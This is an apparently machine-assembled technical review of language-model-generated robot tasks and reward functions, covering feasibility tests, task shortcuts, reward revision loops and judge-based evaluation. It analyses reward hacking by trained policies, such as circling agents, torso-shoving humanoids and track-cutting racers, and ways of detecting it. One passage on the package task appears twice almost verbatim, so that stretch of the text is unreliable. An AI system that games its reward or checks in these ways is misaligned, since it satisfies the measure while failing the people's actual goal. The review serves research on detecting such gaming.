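The inspection proved 35 of the 400 tasks feasible and did not determine whether the other 365 were, so the true share of feasible tasks could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%. For multi-skill tasks, the most common obstacle was that the testing tools couldn't yet handle the goal or the actions, which provides little evidence about the tasks themselves.

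How much a run of failures proves depends on the solver. Suppose one generated task in ten is impossible, and a solver has a fixed chance $q$ of completing a feasible task at each attempt. After $n$ failures in a row,

$$P(\text{impossible} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,(1-q)^n}.$$

After ten failures, the probability that the task is impossible is 16% for a solver with $q = 0.05$, 51% for $q = 0.2$ and 99% for $q = 0.5$. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A solver that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, so failures after the first add no evidence that the task is impossible.

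In RoboGen, reinforcement learning alone failed completely on most of 12 tasks involving doors, lids and similar moving parts. The system did far better on the same tasks when it could also use motion planning to reach and grasp the part. A team that had tested feasibility with reinforcement learning alone would have thrown away mostly good tasks.

A successful solution also falls far short of showing that a generated task is useful for practice. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, found that RoboGen's recorded solutions to a task all start from the same state, so they prove the task feasible only from that state. When they trained policies on these recordings and changed the scene layout, the colours and the robot's starting pose, the policies succeeded 0% of the time. They attribute this to the single starting state and the poor quality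 of the solutions.

### Shortcuts around the intended skill

A shortcut does the most harm when a task is meant to test a particular kind of reasoning. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles for a two-armed robot. In one, the robot must pick up a bank card that lies flat on a small table and is too thin to grip. The intended solution is to drag the card to the edge with an eraser. The instruction gives only the goal, so a robot that found some way to pinch the card directly would have followed it. That would be a good solution for someone who wants the card, but the puzzle would no longer test tool use.

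RoboWits therefore has a verifier, a language model with access to the simulator's tools, that reviews each proposal before anyone builds the scene. It rejects tasks that the simulator can't represent and solutions that need extreme precision or very fast motion. It also looks for much easier alternative solutions and rejects the task if it finds one. A rejected variation goes back to the model that proposed it for up to three rounds of revision.

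To test the result, three people tried 60 of the finished tasks by remote control, with two minutes per attempt. They solved all 60, judged 58 free of shortcuts, and found the model's intended solution feasible in 55. The other five tasks could be solved even though the intended solution didn't work, so a broken intended solution is also only weak evidence that a task is impossible.

Two shortcuts in 60 is a low rate, although with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Training policies on these tasks by reinforcement learning would be a harder test. Lin and colleagues evaluated only policies that imitated human demonstrations or relied on a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, and none went through millions of rounds of trial and error that might have uncovered an easier way.

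Removing one shortcut can also open another. RoboWits creates variations by blocking a known solution and adding an object that allows a different one. For instance, it fixes a container to the table so that the robot can't tip out the cube inside. These variations were meant to require new ideas, but the assigned difficulty rose by only 0.14 points on average on a five-point scale, and in at least one case it fell by two points.

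### Cheap tests before training

Several of these defects are much cheaper to detect than to train on.

| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the success check on many starting states | Goals already reached | Goals reached a moment later |
| Run a policy that never moves | Objects that settle, roll or spring into place | Anything that needs contact with the robot |
| Run a random policy | Goals reached by bumping into things | Shortcuts that need several deliberate moves |
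| Start in the goal state and wait | Impossible or unstable goals, checks that never pass | Whether the robot can get there |
| Search for a shorter solution | Shortcuts, skipped steps | Shortcuts the search doesn't find |

Running the check at reset would catch the eyeglasses task immediately, unless the check contains the same error about the joint as the scene. Rendering the starting state and having a vision-language model describe it would be a more independent test, and Wang, Xian and colleagues suggest something similar.

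The motionless policy should run for a whole episode. RoboGen's list includes opening and then closing a toilet lid, a task that can end in the same state as it began. A check of only the final state would pass a robot that did nothing. The motionless policy also exposes scenes where bad physics completes the task without the robot, for example when overlapping objects push each other apart. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that the objects in RoboGen's scenes often collided on loading.

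A random policy can sometimes succeed at a sound task, and when the reward is sparse, a learner needs occasional lucky successes to have anything to learn from. Luck is a problem when it accounts for much of the reported result. If a random policy succeeds 50% of the time and a trained one 60%, the trained policy has closed only a fifth of the gap to perfect success. If 1,000 random episodes produce no successes, the accidental success rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

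Before running any physics, RoboPlayground checks the task for circular demands, such as block A resting on B, B on C and C on A. It then places the blocks in the goal arrangement, lets them settle for 50 simulation steps without any robot action, and requires the success check to return true. The blocks must stay within a centimetre of their positions for another 50 steps. These tests show that the goal can exist, but not that the robot can achieve it, so a stable tower behind a wall would also pass.

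Shortcuts are harder to find. A planner can search for the solution with the fewest steps, and a person can then compare it with the intended one. If GPT-4 divided a task into eight steps and the planner finishes in two, either GPT-4's plan had unnecessary steps or the check is missing a requirement. Another test is to remove the object that the skill is supposed to depend on. If the robot can still pick up the bank card without the eraser, the task doesn't require the eraser.

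### The generator as an optimiser

A system that generates tasks until enough of them pass its filters is optimising for the filters. The kind of task that passes most easily will fill the collection, and if the system gives the model accepted tasks as examples, the model will generate more of the same kind.

The rules for fixing a rejected task therefore deserve as much attention as the filters. When a RoboPlayground task fails validation, the system may move objects, relax geometric constraints or rewrite part of the success check. For example, the check for a three-block tower might fail because the top block slides off. Loosening the tolerance could make the task pass validation, but the check might then count a block leaning against the tower as stacked. AgenticTask forbids this kind of fix. Its generating agent may change the object or the kitchen layout but must keep the requested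 interaction and the goal.

Filtering tasks by the policy's success is even riskier. For example, a generator might propose 40% tasks that a fixed policy has mastered (95% success), 40% tasks at the edge of its ability (30%) and 20% tasks beyond it (0%). The system keeps each task that the policy solves, and in the next round the generator imitates the mix of tasks that the system kept.

| Round | Proposals already mastered | Overall success |
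|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% |

Anyone who watched only the success rate would think the robot was learning quickly.

Designers of curricula (sequences of tasks that adapt to the learner) know that tasks can be impossible or already solved. OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write new environments and rewards in code, and prompts them for tasks that are interesting and neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. These qualities are hard to measure. A simple score for learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. It is zero for tasks that the policy always or never solves and highest at $p = 0.5$.

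A defective task can get the top score. Suppose the task is to open a window that starts open in half of the starting states and is jammed shut in the rest. Every policy succeeds half the time, including one that never moves, so the task will always look ideal for learning. Subtracting the motionless policy's success rate from that of each policy would expose the defect.

Rewarding improvement in $p$ instead would also rule this task out if the measurements were exact, but they rarely are. With 20 test episodes before training and 20 after, the apparent change on a task with a constant 50% success rate has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Among 100 such tasks, the largest apparent improvement will typically be about 40 points, and a curriculum that picks the task with the fastest measured improvement will pick that one.

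Novelty is also hard to measure. Chen, Xu and colleagues used several language models to score how varied task descriptions were. The task generator BBSEA scored much higher than another generator, GenSim, with one model (1.28 against 0.75) but slightly lower with a second (0.29 against 0.34). A generator rewarded for a high score could raise it just by rewording its tasks. The scoring model may treat "open the drawer" and "gain access to the drawer's contents" as different tasks, but a robot that has mastered one has little left to learn from the other.

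A curriculum therefore needs a held-out check, such as a fixed set of tasks that people wrote before training began. Eurekaverse (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to design obstacle courses for a four-legged robot and adapts them as the policy improves. The resulting policies also worked on a real robot, where they outperformed policies trained on courses that people had designed. The real-robot test serves as a held-out check because generating easier courses could have raised scores in simulation without helping the robot cross real obstacles.

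## Revising rewards from training statistics

When a reward leads to unwanted behaviour, the language model that wrote it usually revises it using a short list of numbers from the training run. The problems the model can fix depend on what those numbers measure.

### One reflection from a humanoid

Ma and colleagues print a reward reflection from Eureka's humanoid task, where the robot should run as fast as possible. GPT-4 had written the reward

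$$r = e^{v} + e^{h},$$

where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second and $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. The reflection listed ten snapshots from training, three of which are in the table.

| Quantity | First snapshot | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Height term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Fitness (forward progress) | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Episode length (steps) | 32 | 128 | 136 |

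The height term stays constant, and the speed term far outweighs it. By the last snapshot, running 0.1 metres per second faster adds about 21 points per step, while raising the torso by 10 centimetres adds about 0.34.

GPT-4 responded by dividing the speed by 5 and the height by 10 inside the exponentials and adding a penalty on large motor commands. At the same speed and height, the extra 0.1 metres per second is now worth about 5 times as much as the 10 centimetres, down from about 62 times. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

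GPT-4 may have misread the flat row, though. The height term stayed near 3.27, which means a torso 1.18 metres up, because the robot was already at that height in the first snapshot, presumably because an episode ends once the robot falls. Eureka's prompt instead attributes flat components to training being unable to optimise them as written. GPT-4's rewrite also made the term less sensitive to height, since a torso on the floor now earns 1.00 and one at 1.18 metres earns 1.13.

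None of the four rows describes the arms or the feet, so a smooth run and a flailing one at the same speed and height would produce the same figures. Every component GPT-4 adds to the reward gets a row in the next reflection, so it could have tracked hard landings by adding a component that used the force-sensor readings in the humanoid's observation code. But nothing in these figures indicated that hard landings might be a problem.

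### Eureka with and without reflection

Ma and colleagues tested whether reflection helps by removing the rows for the reward's components from Eureka's feedback, which left only the snapshots of fitness. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell most for robots with many joints. This comparison averages over independent runs of Eureka, whereas the paper's main results take the best run.

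The 28.6% therefore measures the contribution of the component rows, since both versions still received fitness scores. Another comparison tested the whole cycle of feedback and rewriting. Two rounds of 16 samples did better than keeping the best of 32 first drafts, so revision helped more than sampling extra first drafts.

Both experiments measured fitness, so a revision that produced a more violent dash would count as an improvement. The kettle task has the same problem. Starting from a human-written reward, GPT-4 received a reflection with a success rate of 0.00 at every snapshot, and the term for bringing the spout to the bucket never rose above 0.12 out of a possible 0.5. One round of revision raised the reported success rate from 11% to 91%, but the success check ignores whether any water pours. Eureka's automatic loop leaves open whether revision repaired the rewards or concealed their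 flaws, because Eureka used the same measure to select the rewards and to report the results.

### A warning for high reward and low success

Wang and colleagues' audit in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found reward functions that rewarded an agent for walking in circles. They also built a loop to fix such functions. The loop tests each function in a short training run, or *probe*, of 500 episodes. If fewer than 95% of episodes succeed, the language model revises its code using the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings. After at most three revisions, a new policy trains for 3,000 episodes.

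The main warning is for possible reward hacking. It appears when

$$\bar{r} > 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad p < 0.2,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean shaped reward per episode and $p$ is the success rate. An agent that collects plenty of reward and rarely finishes the task is probably being paid for something else. A second warning, for weak shaping, appears when both figures are below 0.1. A third is for stalled learning, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it can never appear after a 500-episode probe.

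The main results are averages over ten runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards. DoorKey-8×8 is the world with a key, a door and a goal, and in KeyCorridor the agent searches for a key along a corridor.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot reward | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

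Revision didn't help everywhere. In the small world with lava, the agent reached 54.4% with the revised reward, below the 64.4% it reached without shaping.

Extra training doesn't explain the gains. Agents trained on one-shot rewards for as many episodes as the whole revision process used reached 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 and 54.8% on KeyCorridor.

### How much the warnings contributed

The warnings may matter less than they seem to, as the reward that gave an agent a bonus for carrying a key shows. The agent's success rate rose from 29% in the first probe to 67% and then 78%, and the final policy reached 99% after six times as much training as a probe. Haiku removed the bonus in the first revision. None of the three warnings can appear at 29%, 67% or 78% success, so Haiku must have worked from the numbers and from a fixed list of common mistakes in every revision prompt. The first item on that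 list was a ban on bonuses given at every step.

Wang and colleagues separated these ingredients by removing them from the prompt.

| Feedback for revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The fixed list recovered much of the gain, and the remaining differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. On DoorKey-8×8, the whole gap comes from one run, which reached 1% without warnings and 100% with them. The other nine runs averaged about 97% either way. A warning may have caused the improvement in that run, but one run isn't enough to tell.

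Given only numbers, the model did no better on KeyCorridor than an agent with no reward shaping. So the model can tell from a low success rate that something is wrong, but not what. Much of the diagnosis came from a list written by people who had already studied how these rewards fail, and such a list is hard to write for an exploit nobody has seen yet.

Wang and colleagues tested whether putting the list of mistakes in the first prompt could replace the revisions. They gave three models the list and a full description of the simulator's interface from the start, then compared each model's first reward with the revised version. Each pair shared the same first reward and random seed.

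| Model | Task | First reward | Revised | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
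| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

The better prompt alone raised Haiku's first rewards by about 21 points on each task, but none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

Revision may still help. The most promising result is Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where four of ten runs changed, all for the better. If revision made no difference, four changes would all go the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, which becomes 0.75 when multiplied by six to correct for the six comparisons. With only four changed runs, the result could not have passed this test, however large the improvement.

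The 86.7% on KeyCorridor also looks lucky. Wang and colleagues reran the default version of the loop as the baseline for several smaller experiments, with at most five runs each, and it averaged between 35% and 71%. In one of these experiments, removing the warning for stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning can never appear, which shows how much results from three runs can vary by chance. Removing the reward-hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the warning was doing harm, but that difference may also be due to chance.

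A simpler search did about as well as the loop with warnings. The model wrote two candidates, kept the better one and revised it twice using the training statistics. Its prompt included the list but no warnings. With the same number of episodes and model calls, the simpler search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the loop, but neither difference is clear.

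The final success rate comes from a new training run, but it is not a held-out check on whether the loop repaired the exploits, because the loop used the same measure to decide whether to revise. This matters less in these grid worlds than it would for a robot. An agent that reaches the goal has done nearly everything people wanted, while one that walks in circles or carries the key around aimlessly fails, so the rise from 58% to 98% suggests that the old exploit is now rare. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a humanoid, because its success check may accept a gait that people would reject.

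### False alarms on running robots

When Wang and colleagues applied the same warnings to two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the reward-hacking warning appeared in every round. These tasks have no definition of success, so the code always recorded a success rate of zero. The mean reward was around 2,000, far above the limit of 0.5, which suits grid worlds where finishing the task is worth at most 1. After these repeated warnings, Haiku removed reward terms that had been helping.

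On HalfCheetah, the loop's policies scored 2,040 on average, compared with 2,190 for one-shot rewards, but scores vary so much between runs that the gap could be chance. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with two others. One appears if the return in the second half of the probe is less than 90% of the return in the first half, and the other appears if the return changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but the average of 2,215 was no clear improvement on one-shot rewards. Hopper mainly needed more training. It reached 882 after 1,600 episodes with no shaping, while the corrected loop reached 472 with 1,000 episodes of final training after its probes.

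The replacement also drops what made the original warning useful, the check for disagreement between the reward and a separate measure of success. The new rules check only whether the return is rising. A policy that is getting better at an exploit will have a rising return, so neither warning appears.

### Short trials with an incompetent policy

In a loop that relies on short probes, a reward can also look bad because the policy hasn't learned enough to benefit from it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE* with a simulated arm that has to open a cabinet. At several points in training, they copied the policy, briefly trained each copy on a different one of three hand-designed rewards, and compared the copies' success.

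The table shows which reward won most often. Bold marks results that Wu and colleagues count as reliable, meaning the same reward won at least three quarters of the repeats by a clear margin.

| Training so far (steps) | 50-step trial | 100-step trial | 200-step trial | 400-step trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | **C** | **C** |
| 1,500 | **B** | **B** | C | **C** |
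| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

At 500 steps, no trial was reliable, and the reward that won most often did not win at any later point. Until the arm reaches the handle, the data can't distinguish between two rewards for pulling it. Early in training, a reward with generous guidance tends to look best because it is the only one the policy can improve on.

Competence alone doesn't solve this, because no trial at 2,000 steps was reliable either. At 1,500 steps, trials of 50 and 100 steps reliably selected reward B, while trials of 400 steps reliably selected reward C. A loop could therefore get consistent results from short trials and still keep the wrong reward.

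Wu and colleagues suggest starting with a reward that guides a weak policy and switching later to one closer to the task. Over eight runs, switching early gave an average peak success score of 0.389, against 0.215 for using the later reward throughout. The difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.305$), and giving the single-reward method the extra computation that the trials needed raised its peak to 0.339. The final scores differ more, at 0.163 with the switch and 0.019 for the single-reward method with extra computation. Eureka's published results use the best of ten checkpoints in each run, which would hide a drop like the one from 0.339 to 0.019.

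When language models wrote the rewards, the best schedule depended on the set of candidates. Switching raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another.

Short trials could also lead the loop to reject repairs. Suppose a revised reward no longer gives an arm credit for hovering near the handle, so the policy has to learn to pull. In a short trial, the old reward may still produce better scores, and the loop will discard the repair before it has had time to work. Wu and colleagues don't test this. They checked some schedules on runs that weren't used to choose them, which guards against picking a schedule that was merely lucky. But they used the same kind of success score to choose rewards and to report results, so their experiments can't show whether switching rewards removes an exploit.

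### Six methods and thirty design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has the broadest comparison of revision loops, testing six published methods, including Eureka, on its BIRD benchmark. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, which trains one candidate at a time and uses much less compute. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards, did best on three of the four task groups, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the humanoid tasks. There were few clear differences among the other methods.

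The researchers also switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, in three of the methods. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest, instead of the last one;
- summarising the feedback for the model;
- using task success as the fitness;
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

The first choice is risky if the reward can be exploited, because the policy with the highest reward may be the one that exploits it most. It still helped, which suggests that higher reward usually meant better performance on these nine tasks. The third is easier to explain, at least in part, because success rate was also the final score on six of the nine tasks.

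Numeric reflection and feedback on individual components, two main ingredients of Eureka's reflection, showed no clear benefit. This result is compatible with the 28.6% drop that Ma and colleagues found if component figures matter mostly for complicated robots or weaker models. They saw the largest losses on robots with many joints, while BIRD's nine tasks for this experiment involve a single arm or a very simple body. Claude Opus 5 may also need less help than GPT-4 did in 2023.

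Revising a reward also brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. There is a limit to what that can fix. If the reward is $\sum_i w_i f_i$, then the return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(\pi),$$

where $\phi_i(\pi)$ is the discounted total of term $f_i$ over an episode. Two gaits with the same totals get the same return under every choice of weights. If the terms measure only speed and height, no weights can make a walk score higher than a backwards hop at the same speed and height. The model has to add a term, and the statistics for speed and height won't tell it which one.

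Some methods try to force larger changes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that loops like Eureka's settle too early on one design because they keep little of their history. RF-Agent stores every reward in a tree and prompts for different kinds of revision, such as adding or removing terms, changing only the weights, or writing a design unlike the earlier ones. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks, but the method had no clear advantage in BIRD. RF-Agent still selects rewards by the fitness score, as Eureka does.

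The BIRD researchers checked whether revision brings machine-written rewards closer to the reference reward. They used a distance called EPIC, which first removes differences due to potential-based shaping and then computes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of robot movements. On the Meta-World arm tasks, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Unrelated rewards would be about 0.7 apart. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. Distance also hardly predicted the benchmark score, so the search found rewards that trained better policies without recovering the objective that people had written. As with the weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the experts', that isn't evidence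 of gaming.

### Scores kept out of the search

BIRD comes closer than the other studies to testing whether revision repairs a reward, because the two methods that rely on a visual judge, the Reward Design Agent and ERA-U, are not given the score that the study reports. ERA-U still ranked second overall, so its success isn't limited to scoring well with its own judge.

On Meta-World, Eureka and the other methods with access to the benchmark use the same success signal for the search and the final results. On the other three groups of tasks, they use a different score for the final results. On the humanoid tasks, this score detects rocking in place but not hopping forwards.

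None of these scores tracks a particular exploit from one round to the next. The human ratings also came from outside the revision loop, but the raters didn't compare policies from before and after a revision. BIRD therefore provides independent evidence of how well policies perform, but doesn't establish whether revision removed an exploit.

While developing ERA-U, the researchers tried checking the rewards themselves before training, by testing whether each candidate scored an expert demonstration higher than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, because random movement is too easy to beat. A harder test would compare the expert with a known exploit, such as the scripted backwards hop on the humanoid tasks.

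## Revising rewards from watching the robot

The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues uses GPT-5 to revise rewards based on the robot's observed behavior, as in one round of its search on the package task.

The humanoid had learned to lean its torso against the box and shove it to the target. It passed the success check every time within the first two rounds. GPT-5 gave it only 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box, and wrote that the hand contact was weak. It then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands and changed the reward to match. Simplified, the new lines are:

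```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
box_forward = box_forward * both_hands
```

If one hand is firmly on the box and the other is in the air, the minimum is 0, whereas the average would be 0.5. Moving the box with the torso alone therefore no longer earns the reward for forward motion.

Over five rounds, GPT-4.1's rating of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while success stayed at 100%.

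A robot that hops backwards can have the same speed and height figures as one that walks, though anyone watching a recording could tell them apart. Several systems therefore have the model revise the reward using observations of the robot's behaviour, in the hope that it will fix a visible exploit instead of concealing it.

The reward-writing model can receive observations of the robot in three ways. A person can watch a recording and write down what the robot did wrong, a visual judge can score or criticise the recording, or a person or model can compare two recordings and pick the better one.

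In a written comment, a person can name a requirement that no term in the reward covers, so the model has something specific to add. A choice between two recordings can help rank policies, but it gives at most one bit of information and no reason, so it doesn't identify what to change. REvolve, which rates policies by people's choices between videos, therefore adds people's written criticisms to the prompt.

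### A person's comments on a running humanoid

In a side experiment with Eureka, Ma and colleagues had a person teach the simulated humanoid to run through written comments alone. The comments replaced the automatic reflection, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. The team kept the comments colloquial so that giving feedback would require no expertise. They wanted qualities such as a natural gait, which are hard to express in a fitness function.

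Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the humanoid trained on the automatic loop's best reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

The lower speed matters because fitness for this task measures only forward progress, so the automatic loop would have ranked the preferred policy below the other one and discarded its reward.

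The students' votes played no part in the search, so they are a held-out check. With 20 voters, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But all 20 compared the same two policies, so the result doesn't show how often written comments would help. The students also judged only from videos, and a run can look steady while its landings strain the knees. Ma and colleagues don't report torque or landing force for either gait.

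### The Reward Design Agent and the package

A person would need a long time to watch every policy in a search that trains 40 of them, so the Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues uses GPT-5 to watch them instead. One round of its search on the package task shows how the revision works.

The humanoid had learned to lean its torso against the box and shove it to the target. Its success rate reached 100% within the first two rounds. GPT-5 gave it only 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box, and wrote that the hand contact was weak. It then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands and changed the reward to match. Simplified, the new lines are:

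```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
box_forward = box_forward * both_hands
```

If one hand is firmly on the box and the other is in the air, the minimum is 0, while the average would be 0.5. So the robot no longer earns the reward for forward motion by moving the box with its torso alone.

GPT-4.1's rating of how well the robot followed the instruction had risen from 0.30 to 0.68 by the end of the five-round search. Eureka's reward for the same task scored 0.28. The revision directly targeted this fault, which the success rate could not have revealed.

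The revision may still have left a variant of the fault in place, because the printed code tests whether both hands touch the box but not whether they do the pushing. A humanoid could rest its hands on the box and keep pushing it with its chest. Lee and colleagues don't report how much of the pushing force passes through the hands, which would show whether this happens.

Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though its success rate was slightly lower. On 12 tabletop tasks the gap was smaller, 0.95 compared with 0.87, perhaps because short tasks have fewer wrong ways to reach the goal.

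Lee and colleagues also added the system's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a task where an arm plugs in a charger.

| Version | Instruction following | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's loop | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + training starts from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + analysis of recordings | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Analysing the recordings made by far the largest difference. Along with the recordings, GPT-5 receives the reward code and the values of the reward components at each step, and is instructed to use those values when deciding whether a subtask succeeded. The values helped on the package task, because the hand-contact component was only 0.14 to 0.25. But they can also mislead GPT-5 if a component is faulty. In a printed analysis of the charger task, it treats the grasp as certain because the grasp component had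 jumped to 1, which means it relied on the code it was supposed to be judging.

### When one model grades another's choices

GPT-4.1 produced the 0.70 and the 0.47 by rating five videos of each policy, four times each, on a five-point scale. It took no part in the search, so its ratings count as a held-out check, but not a very independent one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI and work from recordings and the same instruction, so they may well make the same mistakes. The comparison also favours the Reward Design Agent because it selected rewards using one model's ratings of recordings, and the final grade is another model's ratings of recordings.

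A simple model gives an idea of how much this could inflate the result. Suppose the guiding judge gives a policy the mark $q + b + e_1$ and the grader gives it $q + b + e_2$. Here $q$ is the policy's true quality, $b$ is an error that both judges make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors of their own. If all of these vary independently and follow normal distributions, then after the guide picks its favourite candidate, the share of the grader's reported gain that is real is on average

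$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of $q$ and $b$. With 0.2 for quality and 0.1 for each kind of error, the favourite among eight candidates is on average 0.23 better than a typical one, and the grader reports 0.29. Rating each video four times can shrink $e_2$ but does nothing about $b$.

This covers a single round of selection. Over several rounds, GPT-5's criticisms also become reward terms that policies train on, so the shared error could grow.

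Shared error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a throw and a push are easy to tell apart. Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised both GPT-4.1's rating and the success rate, which went from 0.20 to 1.00. If the search had mostly been exploiting the judge's mistakes, success should not have risen so much. But the success rate isn't an independent test either, because GPT-5 reads the code of the success check and is prompted to add a large bonus for passing it. Ratings from people who didn't know which method had trained each policy would be more convincing, but Lee and colleagues report none.

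### ROOT and the limits of a model panel

ROOT, which produced the trot that Sadikoglu and colleagues ran on a real Go2, checks its results in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro critiques videos of each policy from several angles. ROOT stores every attempt, including failures, in a tree along with its plan and outcome. Before each new attempt, one instance of the model proposes a change, another challenges it, and a third selects which earlier reward to start from.

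In the typical failure that ROOT is meant to fix, a robot told to trot pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks and had a panel of three other models rate the final videos. The panel gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best of five rival methods. Readers can judge how reliable that average is from the panel's ratings for the trot.

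| Method | Panel rating (out of 5) | Accuracy from simulator state |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP (learns from a model's preferences) | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The accuracy figure is the product of scores for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a value near zero means that at least one score was very poor. The panel had videos from three angles and some facts from the simulator, yet it rated a policy with 9.8% accuracy almost as highly as the best one. Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that such ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

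They also asked people to compare videos of three other gaits. People preferred ROOT to its rivals in 51 to 63% of comparisons. If every comparison had a winner, the lower figure is barely better than chance. On a sideways crab crawl, people favoured ROOT although its feet matched the target pattern less often than the best rival's did (48% against 65%). They may have cared about posture, which that measure ignores, or they may not have been able to see the foot contacts clearly.

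Sadikoglu and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on the same three gaits. Average accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7% without the history of earlier attempts, and to 1.9% when they also removed the video feedback. The second drop is encouraging for visual revision because accuracy is measured from simulator state, not judged from video, but it is much smaller than the first. They did not test a version with history but no video. The published spreads cover repeated runs of one selected policy, not repeated searches, so luck in a single search could account for some of the difference.

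### Comparing racing drivers in Gran Turismo

The best evidence on what a human viewer adds comes from a video game. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained racing agents from the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". (The lead author is not the Ma of the Eureka paper.) Sportsmanship has no obvious fitness function, and the search didn't use one.

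In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and the team trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared all ten pairs of agents, using video and recorded driving data. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into a strength $b_i$ for each agent by assuming that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_i-b_j)}}.$$

One of the researchers watched only the strongest agent and wrote a comment for the next round. A whole search therefore needs about four comments, though it trains 20 agents.

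After the search, the team measured how long each final agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They added the second measure because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. An agent counted as valid if neither time exceeded the longest among five copies of GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained on an expert's reward.

| Version | Valid agents (of 10) | Better than GT Sophy |
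|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, comments by a person | 10 | 3 |
| One agent per round, comments by a person | 8 | 1 |
| Five agents per round, comments by a model | 3 | 1 |

Replacing the person's comments with a model's cut the number of valid agents from ten to three. If the source of the comments made no difference, a gap that large would appear about three times in a thousand. Training five agents per round instead of one raised the number only from eight to ten, which could easily be chance.

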